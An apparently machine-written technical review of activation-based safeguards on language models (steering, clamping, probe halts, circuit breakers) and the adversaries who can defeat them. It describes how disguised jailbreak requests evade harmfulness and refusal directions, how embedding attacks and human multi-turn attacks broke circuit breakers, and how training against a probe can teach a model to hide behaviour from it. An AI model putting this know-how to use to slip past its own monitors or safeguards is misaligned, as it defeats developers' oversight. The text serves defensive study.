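# Which adversaries runtime activation interventions on language models can stop

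## The interventions, and who might try to defeat them

A runtime activation intervention is a safeguard that acts inside a language model while the model is producing its answer. Most safeguards work on text, for example by filtering the user's message or having a second model review the reply. A runtime activation intervention works on activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it produces each word. It either changes those numbers or checks them for signs of harm and stops the answer if it finds any. Released models already use the method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company released two models of that family, Sol and Terra, with classifiers that monitor the model and can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

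How useful such a safeguard is depends on what the person trying to get past it can do. An intervention that stops someone typing into a chat window may not stop a customer who can retrain the model, and it can be irrelevant to someone who has their own copy of the model and can run it without the intervention.

### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks of many layers stacked in sequence. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which examined how firmly chatbots hold to their default character, studied models including one with 64 layers and one with 80. For each token, the model starts with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. One part of the computation, attention, brings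 in information from earlier tokens, and another part, a small network called an MLP, processes each token on its own. The running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

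Layers only add to the stream, so an activation contains everything the earlier layers have added. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 2*l* + 1 contributions at the input of layer *l*: the token's starting vector, plus one attention result and one MLP result from each of the *l* earlier layers. An edit at that point acts on their sum, and every later layer computes from the edited value. The edit also affects later tokens, because attention uses the activations of earlier ones.

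Activations are different from weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what each layer computes. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas activations exist only while the model runs and differ with every text. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes steering, the simplest of the interventions, as changing the model's internal state during a run through the layers without changing the weights.

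To intervene on harmfulness or refusal, an engineer first has to find it among the thousands of numbers in an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Multiplying the activation by the arrow, number by number, and adding the products gives the activation's component along the direction, which indicates how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts that earlier studies located this way.

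The usual way to find a direction is by subtraction. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to refusal. They ran a model on a set of harmful prompts and recorded its activations at a given layer, at a given position just after the user's instruction. They did the same with a set of harmless prompts. Then they averaged each set and took the difference:

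$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging cancels out what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic. Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets have in common, such as being English requests to a chatbot. The remainder, *r*, is what separates harmful requests from harmless ones, including the refusal if the model refuses the harmful ones. The length of *r* is the distance between the two averages, and dividing *r* by its length leaves only the direction. The procedure gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position, so researchers still have to choose among them.

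The contrast can also be between two ways of answering the same question. Lu and colleagues had models answer 240 questions in 275 different roles, such as gamer and oracle, and also as themselves. They then subtracted the average activation of the role-playing answers from the average of the ordinary ones. They call the result the Assistant Axis, and it measures how close a model is to its usual helpful character.

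Subtracting activations always produces a direction, whether or not the model represents the concept as a single thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts separate directions from different sets of prompts that a model should refuse, and argues that refusal involves more than the single direction of the 2024 work. Conversely, *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, points out that contrasts for different values can produce similar vectors, so steering towards one value largely steers towards the other as well. The same edit can also have different effects, because the result depends on the model's state when the edit is applied and on how later layers process it, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* notes.

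### Four kinds of intervention

**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtracts it. The operator chooses a layer and a strength, and the software makes the same change at every generated token, regardless of the conversation. Adding the refusal direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and it takes little compute to run.

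**Clamping**, or capping, changes an activation only when its component along a direction passes a set limit, and then moves the component back to that limit. Lu and colleagues set a floor along the Assistant Axis. With a floor of 2, a component of 1.5 would rise to 2, and a component of 5 would stay the same. They got the best balance between safety and ability with the floor at the 25th percentile of their measured values. Capping one layer was not enough to be useful, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers in the 64-layer model and 16 in the 80-layer one.

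A **halting circuit breaker** monitors activations without changing them. A probe, a small classifier, scores the activations for a concept such as harmfulness, and generation pauses or stops when the score passes a threshold. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built one that checked every token of the response and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token triggered the probe. A more sensitive probe also interrupts more harmless conversations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists among the advantages of probes that they need little computing power and add minimal delay, but notes that developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version and that they may do worse on the varied inputs of real use.

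The **trained-in circuit breaker** was the main proposal of Zou and colleagues. Developers fine-tune the model so that the activations behind harmful output become useless for producing it. When an answer starts to turn harmful, the text is meant to break down or become a refusal. The safeguard is in the weights, so nothing extra runs during the conversation.

This last point is the most important difference among the four. Steering, clamping and halting are code that whoever serves the model runs alongside it. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them with standard software gets none of the three unless they add them. Some do, since a company building a product on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) may well want its own probe. A circuit breaker is trained into the weights, so it is still there when someone downloads them, but anyone who can change the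 weights may be able to train it out.

The trained-in circuit breaker is not, strictly speaking, a runtime intervention, but it belongs with the others because it rests on the same assumption, that a harmful answer has to pass through some recognisable internal state however the attacker phrases the request. A safeguard that acts on that state need not anticipate the countless phrasings that a text filter must. Zou and colleagues treated monitoring the state and rerouting it as members of one family, and trained their probe on the same examples as their fine-tuned model to compare the two. If an attacker can get the same answer by an internal route that avoids the state, all four interventions are vulnerable. Comparing them therefore helps to distinguish cases where somebody removed the safeguard from cases where it was in place but acted on the wrong thing.

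### Who is on the other side

A threat model states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and a claim that a safeguard works means little without one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal. Two of these goals are relevant to activation interventions. In misuse enablement, the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on using a system. In an integrity violation, the attacker wants the system to serve the attacker's ends instead of doing its proper task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful information. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, for instance by getting an agent (a model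 that carries out tasks with software tools) to leak private data or delete files.

NIST separates attackers by access into those who can only send queries, those who control resources that the model will read, such as web pages, and those who control the model. The last group includes both customers who fine-tune through a provider's programming interface (API) and people who have the weights. Activation interventions require treating these two separately, because the provider still runs a customer's fine-tuned model and can apply any steering code or probes to it, whereas someone who has the weights decides whether to run any interventions at all.

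Two further cases, the ordinary user and the model itself, are not attackers in the usual sense. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in which users who were not seeking harmful output were in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. They found that the model could drift from its normal character until it encouraged the user's isolation or delusions. The model itself is the adversary if training has left it with aims that its developers did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum expects detection methods, including probes, to work against such misaligned models as well as against human misuse.

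The first five rows of the table are ordered roughly from least control to most. The model comes last because it has a different kind of control.

| Case | Controls | Out of reach | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with no hostile aim | Their own messages | Weights and serving code | Information, help or company |
| Prompt-only attacker | Their own messages, over as many attempts as the provider allows | Weights and serving code | An answer that the provider wants to withhold |
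| Author of retrieved text | A web page, email or document that an agent reads | The user's request, weights and serving code | An action against the user, such as leaking data |
| Fine-tuning customer | Prompts and training examples, and through the examples the weights | Serving code | A served model that no longer refuses |
| Holder of the weights | Weights, activations and serving code | Nothing | A model with no safeguards, on their own machine |
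| The model itself | Its output, and perhaps to some degree its own activations | Serving code, unless it gains access to the machines it runs on | Whatever unintended aim it has acquired |

One person can move between rows. An attacker who can only prompt a commercial model can practise on an open-weight model, and NIST warns that attacks developed on open-weight models sometimes carry over to closed ones.

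### Knowledge, budget and the counting of successes

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a system, which is separate from how much control they have over it. A white-box attacker knows the system in full, including its design and weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the responses to queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know a model's architecture but not its weights. Nasr and colleagues further divide the black-box setting by whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind each output or only the finished text.

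These terms do not correspond exactly to the rows of the table. A fine-tuning customer can change weights without seeing them. In many experiments, a "prompt-only" attack is also a white-box attack, because researchers compute it with full access to the internals of an open-weight model and then deliver it as plain text. Researchers run such tests to see how a defence performs in the worst case, but few real attackers on a commercial service have that much information. A successful white-box attack is therefore weaker evidence about what an ordinary chat user can do than about what someone who holds the weights can do.

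Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they reason that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Developers also use large amounts of computing power to search for attacks. OpenAI reports that before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI processor) to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

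The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output or action. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published rates often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them. The most basic problem is that tests differ in what they count as one attempt. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time somebody submits it, a test that allows one try will report about 1%. A test that allows 392 tries and counts the request as a success if any of them works will report about 98%, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 responses per request and its rival scored 31% with one. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model with a reputation for caution, 160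 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. With 50 responses to each, at least one counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

Measured success rates also depend on the judge, the person or (usually) model that decides whether a response was harmful. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. This matters for activation interventions because some of them turn a harmful answer into garbled text where an ordinary model would refuse, and a judge may score garbled text less reliably than refusals. The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as banned political activities, and found that answering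 would clearly have broken the provider's policy in only one case.

Even a sound success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker could respond to the defence. Many evaluations replay a fixed list of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, describes the attacker in such a test as knowing the website and the user's task but not the defence, and using the same page every time. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can at least query it, and adjusts the attack in response. This doesn't require white-box access, because an attacker who sees only whether each attempt worked can still revise the next one.

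Tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attacks can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found rates near zero. Two defences that rely on carefully arranged instructions to the model let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the attacks that the researchers tuned against them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Attacks on defences that had low rates of successful fixed attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time when they were adaptive, in a comparison that used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

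A fixed list contains attacks that once worked on other models with other defences, so blocking them shows only that those particular attacks fail. A motivated attacker will try others. A failed adaptive attack is better evidence, though only up to the skill and budget of whoever tried it, while a successful one shows that an attacker with that level of access can defeat the defence. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their halting circuit breaker only against attackers who did not know the probe was there.

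A fixed test is the right one for the ordinary user in the first row of the table. That user is not searching for a weakness, so a representative sample of conversations measures what they will encounter.

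## What an edit to activations can and cannot guarantee

Some edits to activations come with a mathematical guarantee, which, unlike a test, covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. These guarantees rest on assumptions that an attacker can often break, and the weak points are already visible in the formulas for the edits.

### Three edits worked by hand

Let *h* be an activation and *h′* the same activation after an edit. Additive steering, as Goyal and Daumé (2026) write it in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, is

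$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is a direction and the number α sets the strength. Projection removes the component along a direction *d* entirely:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) describe this edit in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* as an attack, in which someone with access to the activations removes the refusal direction. A defender can apply the same formula to a direction associated with harm. The floor clamp that Lu and colleagues apply to the Assistant Axis is

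$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

where τ is the floor. If the component *h · v* is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds back exactly the shortfall.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first measures how close the model is to its normal character, and the second carries the content of the request. If *h* = (−3, 4), *v* and *d* are both (1, 0), and the floor is τ = −1, then the component of *h* along that direction is −3, which is 2 below the floor. The table also shows what happens to a benign activation, (0, 4).

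| Edit | Effect on (−3, 4) | Effect on the benign (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with α = 2 | (−1, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Projection | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Floor clamp with τ = −1 | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) |

Addition and the clamp have the same effect on the first activation but differ on the benign one. The clamp leaves the benign activation unchanged because it is already above the floor, while addition moves it to (2, 4) because addition makes the same change to every activation. Projection leaves (0, 4) unchanged only because its component is zero, and would move a benign (1, 4). The clamp therefore disturbs ordinary conversations least, but this depends on the component distinguishing ordinary conversations from others.

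The second number is 4 throughout the table. If the later layers can produce a harmful answer from that number, none of the three edits removes the information required. Some versions of steering do change it slightly. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a defence against instructions hidden in retrieved text, rescales the edited activation to its original length. Doing this to the (−1, 4) in the table gives about (−1.2, 4.9), so the content is still there and a little stronger. The later layers also mix the numbers together. Wollschläger and colleagues found that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because editing one can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. The second number is therefore protected from the edit only at the layer where the edit is made.

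### What the theorems promise

The clearest guarantee is for projection. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's internal vectors, proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept if, and only if, the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. Projecting out *d*, a direction found by subtracting averages, meets this condition because the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by *r*, which lies wholly along *d*. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, so its average score for a group depends only on the group's average activation. Once the averages are equal, the classifier has no lower expected error, on any of the standard (convex) measures, than the best classifier that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer.

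This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after projection half the harmful prompts sit at −2 on some other axis, half sit at 2, and all the harmless ones sit at 0. The averages are equal, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that small neural networks may still recover a concept after linear erasure, and the later layers of a language model contain such networks. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) adds that a model may infer the missing concept from other information the edit preserved. The averages also describe a particular collection of texts, and an attacker can write something that resembles none of them.

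Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove a guarantee for additive steering. They define a behaviour score *B* as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. With steering of strength *s*,

$$B(s) \geq \tanh(\Delta\lambda s + \operatorname{artanh} B_0)$$

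Here *B*₀ is the score without steering, λ relates the strength to the size of the change in the last layer, and Δ is the margin by which that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. Because tanh levels off at 1, enough steering brings the probability of an aligned answer as close to 1 as the operator likes. Suppose a jailbreak leaves a model with a 25% chance of answering acceptably, so *B*₀ = −0.5. Suppose also that Δλ = 1, which is within the range of 0.1 to 3 that Wolf and colleagues estimated. A strength of 1 then guarantees about a 71% chance of an acceptable answer, and a strength of 2 guarantees about 95%.

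All of this requires Δ to be positive for the query the attacker sends, meaning that steering pushes the last activation towards the aligned answers to that query and away from the misaligned ones. An attacker will look for a query where it doesn't. Wolf and colleagues also show that, if steering acts like random noise on unrelated questions, the model's chance of answering them correctly falls quadratically at first as steering gets stronger, and approaches zero when steering is very strong. An operator can therefore get a near-certain guarantee only by steering so strongly that the model is no longer much use. Goyal and Daumé found that steering a model away from needless refusals can pass the usual checks and still make the model easier to jailbreak.

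### Four conditions for stopping an adversary

These theorems concern a model that the operator runs as intended. Whether an intervention stops a particular adversary depends on more than its formula, and the requirements can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The intervention runs whenever the model generates an answer.
2. The adversary cannot alter it, for example by changing its code, its direction or its threshold.
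3. The harmful behaviour depends on what the intervention acts on.
4. No other internal route yields the same behaviour.

If all four conditions hold, the adversary cannot get the behaviour. Conditions 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. In the two-number example, a harmful answer might depend on the first number being very low, so raising that number stops the answer and satisfies condition 3. But condition 4 fails if a differently worded request gets the same answer through the second number. For a halting circuit breaker, which edits nothing, the corresponding requirement is that the probe's score rises above the threshold on every route to a harmful answer.

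To succeed, an adversary must make at least one condition false, and their access determines which ones they can target. Someone who can only write prompts, or a web page that an agent reads, has to search for an input that takes another route, which attacks condition 4.

A customer who fine-tunes a served model can make the harmful behaviour depend on something else (condition 3) or create a new route to it (condition 4), without needing to know which has happened. However, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how their activations represented the harmfulness of those instructions. A safeguard that uses the representation of harmfulness may therefore survive training that defeats one based on refusal.

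An adversary who has the weights can attack conditions 1 and 2 by leaving the intervention out, rewriting it or, if it is a trained-in circuit breaker, trying to train it out.

The model itself can undermine conditions 3 and 4 if training rewards it for doing so. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe raises an alarm, while other parts of the training still reward the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Training then favours any weight change that keeps the behaviour and lowers the probe's score. The behaviour may come to depend on activations the probe does not read, even if the model has no plan to hide it.

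Prompt writers and weight holders also differ in which activations they can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt reproduces the activations of a steered model. A model accepts a finite number of prompts of limited length, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost surely gives a point that no prompt produces. The result holds for steering vectors computed by subtracting average activations. Even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. Steering a model into harmful behaviour, as a weight holder can, therefore doesn't show whether a prompt could do the same, because the theorem covers only exact matches and many different activations might produce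 the harmful answer an attacker wants.

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

Condition 3 is difficult to check because a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. Suppose the later layers compute the output from the second number alone, but in the engineer's data the first number is low whenever the second is high. A probe on the first number would predict harmful answers perfectly, but clamping that number would not change the output because the later layers don't use it.

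*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) likewise notes that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it when generating text. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats steering as a stronger test than probing, because steering shows whether changing a direction also changes the output. The two tests can give very different results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on medical triage in which a model's activations distinguished hazardous cases with an AUROC of 98%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case scored above a randomly chosen safe one 98% of the time. Four ways of intervening on the model's internals failed to make use of that signal. Russinovich also found two directions that separated attacks cleanly but did not steer the model.

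This is one reason to find directions by subtracting averages instead of using a trained probe's weights. A probe's weights point wherever the two groups are easiest to tell apart, which may be along a minor feature that the model ignores. Russinovich prefers the difference between averages for steering because it follows the way the activations move.

A successful steering test does not identify the cause. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many vectors have the same effect. For a small edit that adds a vector *v*, the output changes by approximately *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix describing how the output responds to each number in the activation. If a vector *u* has no effect (*Ju* = 0), then *J*(*v* + *u*) = *Jv*, so *v* and *v* + *u* steer identically. In tests on two models and five traits, such as formality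 and politeness, adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector made a negligible difference on average. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, even in one case where they pointed in partly opposite directions. Their effects would also be similar if neither vector did much, so the algebra is better evidence than this comparison.

The choice among these equivalent vectors hardly matters for plain addition, but it does matter for a clamp or a probe, because both measure the component along the chosen vector before acting on it. The component along *v* + *u* includes the component along *u*, which has no influence on the answer. An input that changes only the component along *u* can therefore push the measurement past a threshold, or keep it from crossing one, without changing what the model writes.

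On a fixed set of inputs, a circuit breaker that halts the model's answer doesn't need a causal direction, because halting works whatever produced the answer. But an attacker changes the inputs, and a signal that only correlates with a harmful answer can then disappear while the answer stays the same.

Even if a direction causes a behaviour, other directions may cause it too. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation, instead of subtracting averages, to search for directions that induce refusal when added and prevent it when removed. They found several that each control refusal and are unaffected by edits to the others. Harmful answers may depend on fewer or more directions than refusal does, but the finding makes it a poor default to assume there is only one.

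### Why disguised requests can look harmless

A chat model's activations represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so they can mark a request as harmful even when the model accepts it. Zhao and colleagues compared activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the reply begins. For harmful requests that the model accepted, activations at the end of the instruction mostly clustered with those for other harmful requests, but activations at the end of the formatting clustered with those for harmless ones.

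To test whether harmfulness and refusal were different concepts or one concept measured at two points, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. A gate that checks only the refusal direction can therefore miss a request that the model has already represented as harmful.

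Some disguises suppress both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. Requests that gave the model a persona kept the harmfulness signal but suppressed the refusal signal. Reworded requests lost the harmfulness signal but kept the refusal signal, which did not prevent the model from answering. Requests disguised as code suppressed both signals, and their activations lay close to those of harmless prompts.

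The way engineers find the directions probably explains this. The harmful examples are usually plain requests, so subtraction picks out whatever distinguishes plain harmful requests from harmless ones. A disguised request may share its vocabulary and format with harmless text. If the model does not recognise the harm while reading the request, its activations at that point may contain no harmfulness signal for even a well-trained probe to detect.

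The harm often becomes detectable again once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues computed separate directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. Along these directions, answers to persona and reworded requests grouped with ordinary harmful answers. Answers to requests disguised as code could also be told apart from harmless answers, but their signals were weaker.

### The blind spot of gated defences

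Many defences act only when a check on the activations finds something unusual. Mitra (2026) argues in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that such gated defences have an unavoidable weakness. A notice at the start of a November 2026 revision says that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's original experimental results unsupported, including the attack success rates of the defences it compared. The notice says the theoretical result is unaffected, but the original experiments can no longer be used to support it.

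A defence treats a certain region of activations at one layer as benign, for example because they resemble the average harmless prompt, and leaves activations in that region unchanged. If a harmful input's activation stays in the region at every check, the defence never acts, so every later layer receives what it would have received without the defence, and the model gives the same answer. This is also true when the defence checks every token instead of only the prompt, provided every token's activation stays in the region.

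Stated this way, the result is nearly true by definition. It depends on the assumption that harmful inputs of this kind exist and that an attacker can find them, which the argument doesn't prove. Mitra's evidence for this assumption came from the experiments that no longer have support. Chua and colleagues' code-disguised requests provide independent but indirect evidence. They lay near harmless prompts along two directions, but a defence may define its benign region using many more.

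The result also assumes a check at a single layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes inputs that attackers had tuned to move away from the refusal direction at layer 18. By layer 32, the model's processing had moved them back towards the harmful region, where another check might have caught them. An attacker who knew about both checks would have to pass both at once, which is harder, but the same reasoning applies to any input that does.

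Always-on addition has no gate, so the blind-spot result does not cover it. But as Russinovich puts it, "Always-on does not mean unconditional." The fixed strength still sets a sensitivity, and some blandly worded injections get past it. Addition also shifts every activation by the same αv, so the distance between a disguised harmful request and a harmless one does not change. If the two are close together, a strength that makes the model refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other.

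The floor clamp is a gated edit, although its code runs at every token, and its benign region is everything above the floor. Lu and colleagues clamp several layers at once, so an input has to stay above the floor at all of them to escape the clamp. Their measurements suggest that some harmful behaviour could do so. The model's position on the Assistant Axis in one turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the next (*r* = 0.39 to 0.52), although harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant end. Asking the model to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far from its normal character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

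The argument also applies to defences that check the response. The result covers a gate that compares each response token with a benign region at one layer. Mitra instead proposes a probe that is trained to recognise harmful answers and halts the model when its score passes a threshold. This probe also has a region in which it does nothing, which contains every activation that scores below the threshold. Staying in that region is harder than getting past a check on the prompt, because the harmful answer itself must keep a low score while the model writes it, whereas a check on the prompt requires the attacker to disguise only the request. Chua and colleagues found weaker signals in answers to code-disguised requests, which suggests that keeping the score low is sometimes possible.

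## Jailbreak experiments on chat models

Researchers test how hard it is to find an input that escapes an intervention by putting the defence on a chat model, attacking it, and counting the harmful answers. They need experiments because they cannot work this out from theory. Most attackers in these experiments can only send text. The defences tend to do well against existing attacks and much worse against people or programs that keep trying. Several defences also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

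### Representation Rerouting

The standard point of comparison is Representation Rerouting, a trained-in circuit breaker that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. It fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers, and training is meant to make the activations that produce them useless. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, such as ordinary instructional conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

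Llama-3-8B, one of the two models in the experiment, already refused many harmful requests, so the researchers adjusted both training sets. They added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse. They also removed the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept only the answers. The model therefore learned to stop partway through a harmful answer, as it would need to do after a jailbreak had bypassed its refusal.

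Training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original on the same text. Let *h* be the original model's activation and *h′* the new model's. Each set has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h' \rVert}\right) \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

The fraction in the first loss is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the max stops it from pushing them past a right angle. The second loss is the distance between the two activations, so training keeps the activations on benign text close to their original values.

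Suppose the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, −3). The two are at right angles, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. On harmful text, this change reduces the loss to 0, its lowest possible value. On benign text, the same change gives a loss of about 7.1, the distance between the two points. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text loss, then shifts it steadily until the two losses have equal weight at the end.

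Zou and colleagues tested the result on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks.

| | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Plain requests, no attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

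The averages cover ten conditions, including the plain request. Three of the others require the attacker to control the start of the model's reply, its input vectors or its activations. On Llama-3-8B, these three account for two thirds of the original 38.1% average. Across the remaining seven conditions, the defence lowers the average from about 18% to 2.4%. This is a better estimate of its effect against someone who can only send messages, and it is still a large improvement.

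Zou and colleagues expected the improvement to carry over to new attacks because they assumed that the internal state behind a harmful answer does not depend on which attack is used. Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

### A stronger attack on the same models

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made the first serious challenge the same year, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. To attack the two models that Zou and colleagues had released, they altered the input embeddings, the starting vectors that a model looks up for each token. Someone who runs the model can replace these with vectors that correspond to no token, which gives far more freedom than any prompt does.

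Zou and colleagues had tried this type of attack themselves and reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama-3-8B and 15.7% on Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler made a few changes to it and reached 100% on both. Part of the rise came from measuring success over 20 answers per request. Without that change, the rates were 51.7% and 57.2%. The judge model does not seem to have inflated the figures. Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand and found one answer it had wrongly marked as harmful and three harmful answers it had missed.

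The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2 7B Chat. The weakness is therefore not specific to circuit breakers, but they gave no measurable protection against an attacker with this access.

Schwinn and Geisler call access to the embeddings an unrealistically strong assumption for judging a proprietary model, because users of a served model send only text. They consider it relevant mainly to open-weight models, where the same person could also try to train the circuit breaker out. But their result refutes a broader claim by Zou and colleagues, who had presented low success rates for embedding attacks as evidence about the worst case. Evidently, both models could still produce harmful answers, and the earlier success rates were low because the attack was weak.

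### Attackers who can only send messages

Attackers did not need access to embeddings to break the defenses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. The testers could not see the model's internals or output probabilities, but their conversations could be any length. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three worked on the same request independently. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

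Li and colleagues' human testers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests against Representation Rerouting. At least one of six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, succeeded on only 8.3%. Successful human attacks took 13.9 minutes on average.

Representation Rerouting was still the hardest of the four defences for the human testers to break. They broke two defences based on other kinds of training on 75.4% and 87.9% of requests. The fourth defence was Cygnet, a Gray Swan AI model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. The testers reached a success rate of 70.4% against it, although Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for every text attack they tried.

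Cygnet also has a mechanism that detects harmful content and, on the company's chat site, ends the conversation. The 70.4% includes only answers that the testers obtained before this mechanism triggered. The company's API let them continue the conversation afterwards, and they obtained answers to another 17 of the 240 requests, raising the total to 77.5%. A halt evidently protects more when it ends the conversation than when it interrupts one reply.

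Li and colleagues warn that the human and automated results are not directly comparable. The humans had many turns while the programs had one, but some programs used the model's weights. The published comparison also lacks a human success rate for an unprotected Llama-3-8B, so readers cannot tell how much each defence hindered the testers.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested Llama-3-8B with and without Representation Rerouting. They ran automated conversations of up to ten turns, 20 times for each of ten harmful objectives. Their scoring model marked 54.2% of the attacks on the protected version as successful. The rate for the unprotected version was only slightly higher, so Representation Rerouting gave little protection against these multi-turn attacks.

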